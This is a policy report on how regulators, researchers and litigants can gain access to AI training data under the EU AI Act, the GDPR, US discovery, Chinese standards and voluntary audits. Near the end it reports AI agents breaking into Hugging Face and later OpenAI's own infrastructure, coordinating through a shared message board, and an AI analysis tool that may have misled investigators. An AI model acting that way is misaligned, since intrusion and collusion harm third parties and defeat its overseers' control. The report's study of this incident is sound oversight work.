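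Equality bodies and similar institutions, which enforce laws against discrimination, may know best which patterns in a dataset to look for. Under Article 77 they can obtain information and documentation that exist because of the Act. Since the amendments, they must request this material from the market surveillance authority, which gets it from the provider if necessary and passes it on "without undue delay".

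The legislators' stated reasons are to make clear who may use the article and to strengthen cooperation between the authorities. They add that equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. That reply is only as good as those other laws. An equality body whose national law gives it few powers now depends on another authority's speed and priorities, with no fixed deadline. (By contrast, when a national authority refers a suspected breach to the AI Office, the Office must say within four months whether it will act.)

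The wording of Article 77 may limit access further. It covers "information or documentation", while Article 74(12) lists documentation and datasets separately. So a provider could argue that an equality body may read the description of the training data but not the data itself. The equality body could answer that a dataset is plainly information. If the provider's reading prevails, the equality body will have to persuade the market surveillance authority to examine the data.

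### General-purpose models

The Act's powers over general-purpose models focus on documents and the model itself. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request the documentation that a provider must keep and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether it complies. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the provider must supply the information. *Article 92* allows the AI Office, or independent experts appointed by the Commission, to evaluate the model. They can do so if the information obtained under Article 91 was insufficient, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, which means large-scale harm from the most capable models. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

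A further regulation on how the Commission conducts these evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that the draft provided for access to model weights and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers as graduated, with requests for information as the foundation. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

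Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions training datasets. The Commission could use the broad phrase "additional information" to ask for samples or perhaps a whole dataset, but it would have to connect the request to one of the provider's duties. Margoni and King's list of those duties includes documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A question about copyright therefore has an obvious legal basis. For the most capable models, a question about poisoned data could rest on the duties to manage systemic risk and maintain cybersecurity. A request for pretraining data to check whether the data represent older people would be much harder to justify, because nothing like Article 10 applies to general-purpose models.

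Suppose a start-up builds a high-risk system by fine-tuning another company's language model to rank job applicants. A national authority can demand the fine-tuning data, but the start-up never had the pretraining data. Under Article 75(3), an authority that can't finish its investigation without information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. If the model picked up a bias from internet text, such as associating engineers with men, this request may be the authority's only way to learn more about the source of the bias.

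### When the rules take effect

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, left the surveillance powers on their original date and postponed most of the duties that they serve to enforce:

- 2 August 2026: market surveillance powers took effect, including access to datasets, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74* notes. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models started the same day.
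- 2 December 2027: Articles 10 and 15 start to apply to high-risk systems in the Annex III areas, such as hiring and credit.
- 2 August 2028: they start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products.
- 2 August 2030: providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if the system is an old one.

Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then can go on selling the same type and model with no additional obligations. A company could therefore sell its hiring software to a single customer in November 2027 and to hundreds more in 2028 without having to comply with Article 10, as long as the design stays the same. It is unclear how much retraining on newer job applications would count as a significant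 design change.

Legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their authorities, and companies would have faced much higher costs in trying to comply without guidance. These problems were real, but the people whom the systems assess bear the consequences of the delay. The lack of standards also doesn't justify exempting software on sale before the deadline from the data rules indefinitely. A fixed later date, like the one for public authorities, would have given providers time to adapt too.

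### What an authority can do before the duties apply

Even the power to see the data may not be usable from its start date. Article 74(12) covers the datasets of high-risk systems, and the amendments also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, and that the Act will apply to systems already on sale only after a significant redesign. An authority could reply that the legislators postponed three sections of the Act but deliberately did not postpone Article 74, which would make no sense if the power applied to no systems.

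If the authority wins that argument, it must still show that it needs the data for one of its tasks. It can't yet enforce Article 10 or order a company to repair its data under that article, so checking whether the data are representative is a weak reason for a compulsory request. The authority can ask a provider to cooperate voluntarily, or examine data with a willing company in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing scheme that each country must have running by August 2027. Providers are already allowed to process sensitive data to look for bias, under conditions in Article 4a. If evidence of discrimination emerges, an equality body may be able to act under existing discrimination law.

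The Act's prohibitions are already in force, and training data can be evidence of a breach. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems without adequate safeguards whose design or training makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result. The preamble names data cleaning as one possible safeguard, so an authority might well want to know what data an image generator was trained on. Such a generator would not normally be high-risk, and the authority would rely on its general powers under the EU's market surveillance law to demand information and carry out inspections.

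### The first requests, and who is there to send more

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the newly applicable rules on 2 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 requires providers to answer them.

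The EU's requests to AI developers concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies. The requests came a few weeks after several cybersecurity incidents at large AI laboratories, which may explain the priorities. The copyright questions may lead the AI Office to the sources of training data, but Virkkunen did not mention bias.

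How much the AI Office can investigate will depend on its staff. The amended Act requires it to have adequate resources, and the preamble calls for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise. Neither specifies a number, and both leave funding to the EU's normal budget procedure. The Office can recover the full cost of an investigation from a company that has broken the rules, but it must already have the staff to investigate.

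By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. This figure comes from a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank, cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The delay matters most for hiring, credit and education, where providers assess themselves and a national authority will usually be the only body able to demand the data. It also affects equality bodies, which can't use Article 77 until there is an authority to ask.

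### A hiring system, from request to order

Suppose a company trains a hiring classifier on 20,000 past applications, assesses its own compliance and first sells the classifier in March 2028. Women who applied through it complain to the national equality body, which asks the market surveillance authority for the company's documentation. The authority gets the documentation from the company, passes it on and opens an investigation.

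The authority first queries the system with 1,070 applications from men and 1,070 from equally qualified women. The system recommends 40% of the men and 25% of the women for interview. The gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of 2 points, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The company replies that the classifier has merely learned what good managers look for.

The authority needs the training data to test that explanation. It sends a request under Article 74(12), stating that it must examine the labels and the representation of different groups to assess compliance with Article 10. It asks for all 20,000 rows because comparing men and women with the same experience and qualifications divides the data into small groups, and a sample would leave too few people in each. The company provides a secure remote connection.

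In the data, managers interviewed men more often than women with similar applications. Only 50 people in the data are over sixty, although the authority would expect about 1,600 given the provider's customers. The authority asks for the examination for bias that Article 10 requires. If the provider never carried one out, it has breached the Act regardless of what the data contain. If it did and found the gap, the authority will want to know how it responded.

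The authority does not yet need the source code. It might if the company claimed that its training procedure corrects for the managers' decisions, for instance by giving some examples more weight. The gap in the system's recommendations is already evidence against that claim, and the authority could ask for the code only if the data, documentation and further tests did not show whether the claim is true.

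Under Article 79, the authority can then order the company to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it from the market or recall it within at most 15 working days. That is enough time to retrain a small classifier, but probably not to collect more than a thousand applications from older people and have someone assess them fairly, so the company may have to take the system off the market while it does this. If the company ignores the order, the authority can itself restrict or ban the system.

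After the company retrains the classifier, the authority can resend the 2,140 applications, along with new ones in case the company has adjusted the system to the old ones. The company may also have to repeat its conformity assessment, which it would again carry out itself, if the repair counts as a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

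## Access for researchers, litigants and regulators elsewhere

Shortly before the EU AI Act became law, *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) criticised it for giving researchers and civil society no right to see training data. The amendments of July 2026 did not add such a right.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that independent outsiders have uncovered many of the best-known cases of biased AI, often with very little access. The researchers who examined an Austrian system for assessing job seekers, for example, had to work from documentation. Researchers can look for harms that are missing from the list of requirements a certifier checks, and a firm hired by the developer may hesitate to offend its client. The omission is also odd because the Act's preamble says that researchers should be able to use high-quality datasets to develop and assess high-risk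 systems. Hartmann and colleagues want a right of access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems.

The usual objections about secrecy, security and privacy also apply to such a right, but they are reasons to attach conditions to access rather than refuse it. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, recommends vetting researchers, limiting what they can access and monitoring them. The EU's law on online platforms already included similar conditions.

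Without a right under the AI Act, an outsider has to use another law or get the company's consent.

| Route | Who can use it | What it yields | How long it takes | What may be published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | Data from very large platforms and search engines that bear on systemic risks | Several months before access begins | The results, which researchers must publish free of charge |
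| Data protection investigation | Data protection authorities | Personal data and any other information the authority needs | No fixed limit | The authority's findings, without the data |
| Personal access request | Anyone whose data a company holds | That person's own data, and an explanation of certain automated decisions | One to three months, or years if the company goes to court | Whatever the person chooses to reveal about themselves |
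| Freedom of information | In most countries, anyone | Records that a public body holds | Weeks in theory, often much longer | Usually everything released |
| US court discovery | The parties to a lawsuit and their experts | Data relevant to the claims | About ten months from complaint to first inspection in the *New York Times* case | Only what reaches the public court file |
| Voluntary agreement | Whoever the company invites | Whatever the contract provides | Days or weeks once the terms are settled | Whatever the contract allows |

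### Vetted researchers and online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers can apply for data from these services for a particular project. According to Hartmann and colleagues, applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests and show that they need the data to study systemic risks. Newspapers and campaign groups would not normally qualify, but Hartmann and colleagues want the law to let them apply too.

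A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, vets the application and sends the request to the platform. The detailed procedure has applied only since October 2025. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. According to the DSA's preamble, commercial interests should not lead to a refusal when the data is necessary for the research.

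Article 40 neither mentions nor excludes training data. It covers LinkedIn, for instance, and the systemic risks listed in the DSA include harm to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. A researcher could therefore argue that they need the data behind LinkedIn's job recommendations to find out why women see different vacancies from men. The request would be stronger if black-box tests had already found a difference, because the researcher must show that the data are necessary. LinkedIn could offer a sample or run the researcher's analysis itself, and the coordinator would have to decide whether that was enough.

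The same researcher could not use Article 40 to get data from a start-up that sells a hiring classifier to employers, because the start-up does not run a very large platform. Article 40 also does not cover the developer of a language model unless one of the developer's services is a very large platform or search engine.

Under Article 37 of the DSA, an outside firm audits each of these platforms at least once a year. The firm has a right to access all relevant data and the platform's premises, and it gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". However, platforms choose their own auditors and may keep the same firm for up to ten years. The firm checks compliance with the DSA's duties, so it will look at training data only if that data is relevant to one of those duties.

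### What data protection law can reach

Under Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, national data protection authorities can order a company to provide any information they need for their work, obtain all the relevant personal data and enter the company's premises. Job applications are personal data, so an authority could demand all 20,000 rows behind the hiring classifier today, without waiting for the AI Act's data rules to start in December 2027. The text used to pretrain a language model also contains a lot of personal data.

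The data protection authority can investigate only if there is a data protection question. Bias can raise one, because the GDPR requires companies to process personal data fairly and keep it accurate. A backdoor is less likely to, because the GDPR's security duties protect personal data, and a poisoned training example need not contain or expose any.

Individuals have a narrower right. Under Article 15, anyone can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, and the company has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. A woman whom the hiring classifier rejected could obtain her application and her score. If the company also trained the classifier on an application she made five years ago, she could ask for that row of the training data too, including the manager's decision that served as its label. She couldn't obtain anyone else's row, and she couldn't tell from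 her own whether the classifier was biased.

Several hundred applicants could pool their replies, which would give a researcher real data at almost no cost. But the volunteers would probably be people who felt badly treated, so the researcher could not treat them as a random sample. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data, which would put this method at risk.

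People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not.

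Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this argument must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests in each case. A country cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did.

The ruling makes it harder for a company to refuse disclosure by claiming secrecy, because a neutral party can examine the information. It doesn't give access to the training data, though. The customer was entitled to an explanation of one decision about her, and a company can usually explain such a decision without showing her the records of thousands of other people.

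### Freedom of information

When a public body uses an AI system, freedom-of-information law may let an outsider request the records behind it. Journalists obtained Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model this way and examined it. Requesters don't need to belong to a university or have suffered any harm, and they can normally publish what they receive.

This right covers only records that the public body holds. If a city buys a finished fraud-detection system, the supplier may have trained it on other cities' data that the buyer has never seen. Authorities can also withhold personal information and a supplier's trade secrets. Readers may still recognise someone in welfare records without names and addresses, but removing ethnicity or age as well would make a bias audit impossible. A requester may do better to ask for tables that count the people and labels in each group, though some freedom-of-information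 laws do not oblige a public body to create tables it does not already have.

Public buyers could solve part of this problem in advance by writing contracts that require suppliers to give them a copy of the training data, or at least to let an independent auditor inspect it.

### Inspecting training data in a US lawsuit

During discovery in a US civil case, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. Copyright suits have led AI companies to open datasets they had not previously shown to outsiders. Futurism reported that OpenAI let an outside party view its training data for the first time under an agreement with a group of authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates.

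The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and requested training data the following February. OpenAI offered an inspection instead of a copy. The rules appear in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order* (2024), which the parties negotiated and a judge approved on 4 October 2024:

- The newspapers' lawyers and experts work at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, or at another secure place that OpenAI chooses, from 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. on business days. They give five days' notice. If they ask in advance, OpenAI must make a reasonable effort to let their automated searches run around the clock.
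- They use a secured laptop connected only to the computer that holds the data. OpenAI sends them a directory of the data beforehand, with a short description of the layout.
- OpenAI provides search tools. The visitors can ask for other software if they have a licence and supply it seven days ahead, and OpenAI can't unreasonably refuse.
- Phones, cameras and storage devices stay outside. On a separate computer, visitors may note statistics, such as the number of matches, and identify particular files, but they may not copy the data. OpenAI can watch from outside the room to check that nobody does.
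- To take an extract away, visitors save it in a folder called "Print Request". OpenAI has seven business days to produce it or object, and the court settles any dispute that remains.
- Everyone who attends must sign a confidentiality agreement, show photo identification and sign a log. OpenAI receives their names five business days before their first visit.

The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order* (2025) applies nearly the same rules to the data that Microsoft held for post-training OpenAI's models, the training that follows pretraining. In a California case brought by three authors against Anthropic, the parties proposed a similar arrangement in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025). It lists the software on the inspection computer, including pandas, which handles tables, and scikit-learn, which can train small models. The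 plaintiffs wanted these tools for copyright questions, but a bias expert could use them to count the groups in a hiring dataset or test how well postcodes predict ethnicity. Under the proposal, Anthropic could also agree to release parts of the data for inspection elsewhere.

Some courts order a developer to hand over the data. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Debevoise, describes a case in which the judge also told the parties to file an updated security protocol to protect the dataset from cyber breaches. Having a copy helps an expert who needs several attempts at an analysis, but it also increases the risk to the developer.

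### How the inspection of OpenAI's data went

The first weeks went badly, and the two sides disagreed about why. In a joint letter to the judge, the newspapers (News Plaintiffs, 2024) reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had refused to install some software and had shut down searches in progress. Their lawyers and experts had by then spent 27 person-days in the room and found millions of the newspapers' articles, but didn't know how many more there were.

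OpenAI replied in the same letter that the newspapers' consultants had overwhelmed the file system with badly constructed searches, and that the trouble stopped once they managed the computer's resources properly. It said it had organised several hundred terabytes of text for the inspection, built a powerful machine to search it and installed hundreds of tools. It also blamed the newspapers for the late start, saying it had first made the data available in June and had offered much the same rules months before they accepted them.

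Later that November, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines, according to a motion in which the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

The newspapers' main allegation in the motion is that much of this work was unnecessary. In September 2024, OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that the company did "not currently have tools to search" the datasets efficiently. The newspapers say an OpenAI witness revealed in April 2026, six weeks after the period for gathering evidence ended, that the company could run such searches and had already looked for their content. This is one side's account, and the public version of the motion blacks out much of the testimony. Still, it suggests that auditors should ask a company in writing which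 searches it can already run, and which it has run, before agreeing to search a large dataset by hand. They can check the answers on a small portion of the data, which would also show them whether the company is being candid.

Privacy measures can make a dataset unusable. The newspapers also wanted a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which are records of use, not training data. OpenAI removed personal details with an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation by the judge's figures, and the judge called the result "unusable". Before accepting redacted data, a bias auditor should compare a few redacted rows with the originals to check that the tool has not deleted the words or columns the audit depends on.

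### What litigation can and can't give an auditor

The great advantage of this route is that a judge can impose penalties, so a company risks much more by misleading a court than by disappointing a visiting researcher. But a court can order a company to produce only evidence relevant to the claims. Someone who suspects a backdoor, unlike a copyright plaintiff, doesn't know what text to look for, and would first need enough evidence of harm to bring a plausible lawsuit. A job applicant could sue for discrimination and request the training data, though records of how the hiring tool was used would usually matter more, as in the Workday case.

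Litigation is also slow and expensive. By July 2026 the newspapers counted at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings behind their request for penalties. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in November, almost three years after the *Times* sued. A developer can release several generations of models in that time.

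The public learns little from the inspection. OpenAI's training data are for "attorneys' eyes only", so even the newspapers' own journalists cannot see them. A later order, the Southern District of New York's *Stipulated order regarding protective order in NYT and newspapers cases* (2025), lets each receiving party name up to five in-house lawyers to view such material, if they have no part in competitive or editorial decisions. An expert who found evidence of bias while searching for newspaper articles would have to bring it into the case to make it public, and the judge might still keep it sealed.

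### US statutes ask for summaries and test results

No US law gives outside auditors a general right to training data. The closest laws require companies to describe their data or test their systems.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The summaries must include details such as the data's sources, the approximate number of examples and whether the data include personal information. An auditor can use them to decide what to ask for next, but not to determine whether the labels are prejudiced or the data poisoned. Because the law covers only generative AI, it doesn't apply to a classifier that only sorts job applications. xAI is challenging the law in court.

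New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly audits of the outcomes of hiring tools. An independent auditor calculates how often a tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each rate by that of the most often selected group. If the tool recommends 40% of men and 25% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.625. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The audit doesn't cover age, so it could miss the shortage of older applicants in the hiring classifier's training data.

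As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law required developers of high-risk systems to give customers high-level summaries of the training data and an account of how they checked the data for bias. The state attorney general could demand this documentation, but not the dataset itself, and developers had 90 days to comply. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect, so the version in force may differ from the one passed in 2024.

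California also has a law, SB 53, that requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues note that the definition is too narrow to have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because it centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. They add that bills in Congress would require audits of frontier AI companies.

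Older regulatory powers can sometimes go further than these newer laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to produce documents and answer questions. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a demand that asked, among other things, where its training data came from. Like a European data protection authority, the commission must suspect a breach of the law it enforces, and outside researchers can only send it evidence and hope it investigates.

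### China's sampling quotas

China comes closest to requiring an examination of the training data itself. Its 2023 interim rules on generative AI require providers to cooperate with government inspections. Providers must explain, on request, the source, size and type of their training data and how they labelled it, and give inspectors the technical and data support they need. Those offering services to the public that could influence opinion must also file a security assessment with the authorities.

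A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out the security requirements for such services since November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024 that put numbers on the data checks. Under TC260-003, a provider had to reject a source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful. It then had to test the assembled dataset in two ways:

| Check | Minimum random sample | Minimum share that must pass |
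|---|---|---|
| By people | 4,000 items | 96% |
| By keywords, classifiers and similar tools | 10% of all the data | 98% |

Up to 160 of the 4,000 items that people read could fail. Reviewers checked each item against a list of 31 risks, which began with political content that the state forbids and included discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, sex, age and health.

An advantage of China's fixed quotas is that a provider knows how many items to read and how many may fail, whereas Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets no numbers. But the quotas measure the share of objectionable items, which is only one kind of bias. A set of job applications with hardly anyone over sixty would pass, because no single application is discriminatory. A sample of 4,000 would also almost certainly miss a few hundred planted documents among a billion.

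TC260-003 let a provider carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside firm, so the check is not necessarily independent either. The authorities receive the result and can investigate further, but the system gives researchers and the public no access to the data.

### Access by agreement

Where no law requires access, auditors need the developer to grant it. According to Brundage and colleagues, such access is usually negotiated in individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and developers can strongly influence an audit's timing, its scope and what is published.

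In summer 2026, two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face. This example is unusually well documented because OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the main terms of the investigation, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

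Their evidence was mainly transcripts of what the agents did and "thought", not training data. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could have explained why the agents followed each other's requests, but the seven agreed questions didn't cover this. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, citing intellectual property. The report describes in considerable detail how the agents cooperated, but because of these limits it doesn't establish how far their training caused it.

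OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, earlier incidents during training and the company's plans to prevent a repetition.

The company also assembled the evidence. The first visit was to last two days, and the investigators received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and estimated that it had by then seen a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI deserves credit for widening access, but the investigators depended on its goodwill to get it.

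METR's team had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found numerous mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

OpenAI used its right to redact the report. A private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. METR says it knows of no important redactions that the report doesn't disclose. Perhaps more troubling, METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgment during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor who needs the company's permission for the next audit has a reason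 to be lenient in this one, even without being asked.

One commenter on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access US air-crash investigators have, by legislation if companies would not grant it voluntarily. METR's own proposal is milder. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation.

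### What to settle in the contract

An auditor who has no legal power should settle the following points before the work starts:

- *Scope.* The contract should name the datasets and versions, including any fine-tuning data, and let the auditor follow a finding into related material. A fixed list of questions should have a procedure for adding to it. For the hiring classifier, the auditor might begin with the group totals and then need the managers' original notes to interpret the labels.
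- *Selection.* The auditor should choose the sample, or at least the rule for drawing it. If the company draws it, the auditor needs the total number of records and the exact search that produced the sample.
- *Time and tools.* The deadline should depend on when the data become usable, so that days lost to a broken computer don't count. The contract should state how much computing power the auditor gets, which software they can install and who may delete their results. It should also oblige the company to keep the data unchanged until the audit ends.
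- *Redaction.* The company can have a chance to correct factual errors and remove specified secrets within a fixed period. It should give a reason for each removal, and someone independent should settle disputes. The published report should show where material is missing.
- *Publication.* The auditor should be free to publish the conclusions, including unfavourable ones, and to disclose the terms and any payment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could receive a redacted version while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full one.
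- *Legal protection.* Researchers can face claims for breach of contract or copyright, as NTIA notes. The company should promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed rules, and the contract should preserve the auditor's right to report suspected illegality to the authorities.

A company may refuse some of these terms. If it won't let the auditor choose the sample, the auditor can still report what the sample contained, but shouldn't present the result as a finding about the whole dataset. If it insists on a veto over the conclusions, the auditor is better off declining the audit, because readers couldn't tell whether the auditor had found no problems or the company had suppressed them.

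## What open-source exemptions remove and what they leave

An auditor doesn't need a contract to examine a model that anyone can download. The EU AI Act encourages such releases by freeing open-source developers from some of its duties, but it doesn't require them to publish their training data in return. The exemptions don't change the data rules for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, they remove the requirement for the document that would give the AI Office the most information about the data.

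### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibitions, or are subject to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. A hiring classifier is high-risk, so a company that publishes one under an open licence must still meet the data standard in Article 10, and a market surveillance authority can still demand all 20,000 rows of its training data. An open-source spam filter is exempt, but a closed one would have almost no obligations under the Act anyway, so the exemption takes little access away from auditors.

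The exemption is harder to apply to a tool with no fixed purpose. Suppose volunteers train and publish a program that ranks documents of any kind, and an employer then uses it to rank job applicants. The program was not high-risk when the volunteers released it. Under Article 25(1), the employer becomes the provider by giving it a high-risk purpose, and is then responsible for training examples it never collected. The volunteers may be outside the Act altogether, because the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces defines making a system available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free.

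### Open-source general-purpose models

Article 53(1) requires providers of general-purpose models to produce four documents. Article 53(2) exempts open-source providers from two of them: the technical documentation for the AI Office and the information for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

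The technical documentation is useful to an auditor because Annex XI requires it to describe where the data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned them, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The public summary doesn't have to describe the search for bias. A company that publishes its model's weights may therefore have to give the AI Office less information about the training data than a company that keeps its weights private. The Office could still request the information under Article 91, but the provider might have no document ready to send.

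The argument for the exemption is that a small group giving away a model has no income to pay for paperwork, and that outsiders can study the model themselves. This is a good reason to drop the description of the architecture, which anyone can inspect in the released model, but a poor reason to drop the description of the data, which nobody can determine from the weights. Open-source providers must still publish a summary of their training data because, according to the Act's preamble, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about it.

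Article 54(6) also exempts non-EU providers of open-source models without systemic risk from appointing a representative in the EU. Providers outside the EU must normally appoint one, who keeps the technical documentation for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. Under the exemption, the AI Office may have nobody in the EU to contact about a model from a small laboratory outside it.

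### What counts as open source

To qualify for the exemptions, a general-purpose model needs a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use, limits use to research or requires the largest companies to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A model also does not qualify if the provider charges for it. The guidelines allow licences to require users to credit the developer and to place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

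None of these conditions concerns the training data. A developer can therefore meet the Act's test by releasing only the weights and a short description under a permissive licence. That release would not meet the Open Source Initiative's test, which also requires the complete training code.

### Suppliers of components

Under Article 25(4), anyone who supplies a model, tool or other component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who publish components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. For example, a programmer who publishes an open-source tool for cleaning tables doesn't have to help the builder of a hiring system that uses it, but the developer of an open-weight language model is supposed to.

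| What the developer releases | Documents owed under the Act | Who may demand the training data | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system, closed | Full technical documentation | Market surveillance authority, and a notified body where one is involved | Usually an entry in an EU database |
| High-risk system, open | The same | The same | The same, plus the released code or model |
| Other system, closed | Few or none | Nobody under Article 74(12) | Whatever the company chooses |
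| Other system, open | None, unless the prohibitions or transparency duties apply | Nobody under Article 74(12) | The released code or model |
| General-purpose model, closed | Technical documentation, information for builders, copyright policy, summary | The AI Office, if it can tie the request to one of the provider's duties | The summary |
| General-purpose model, open, without systemic risk | Copyright policy, summary | The same, but with fewer duties to tie a request to | The summary, the weights, and information on architecture and use |
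| General-purpose model with systemic risk, open or closed | All four documents, plus risk assessments and incident reports | The AI Office, which can also rely on the duties to manage risk | The summary, and the weights if open |
| Other component, closed | A written agreement with the builder of a high-risk system | The builder, if the agreement provides for it | Whatever the company chooses |
| Other component, open | None | Nobody | The component |

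### The public summary of training content

For most open-weight models, then, the summary is the only account of the training data that the law guarantees. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets its form. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and the level of detail required depends on the kind of data.

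| Kind of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one and a link to it; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and whether they were text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Websites it crawled | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, a description of the content, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
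| Data from its users | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced them |

Small companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The named public datasets are the most useful part of the disclosure for an auditor, who can download and test them. But a provider has to name a dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. A provider that trained on 5 trillion tokens of public text need not name a dataset of 150 billion tokens. It also doesn't have to disclose how it mixed its sources. It reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

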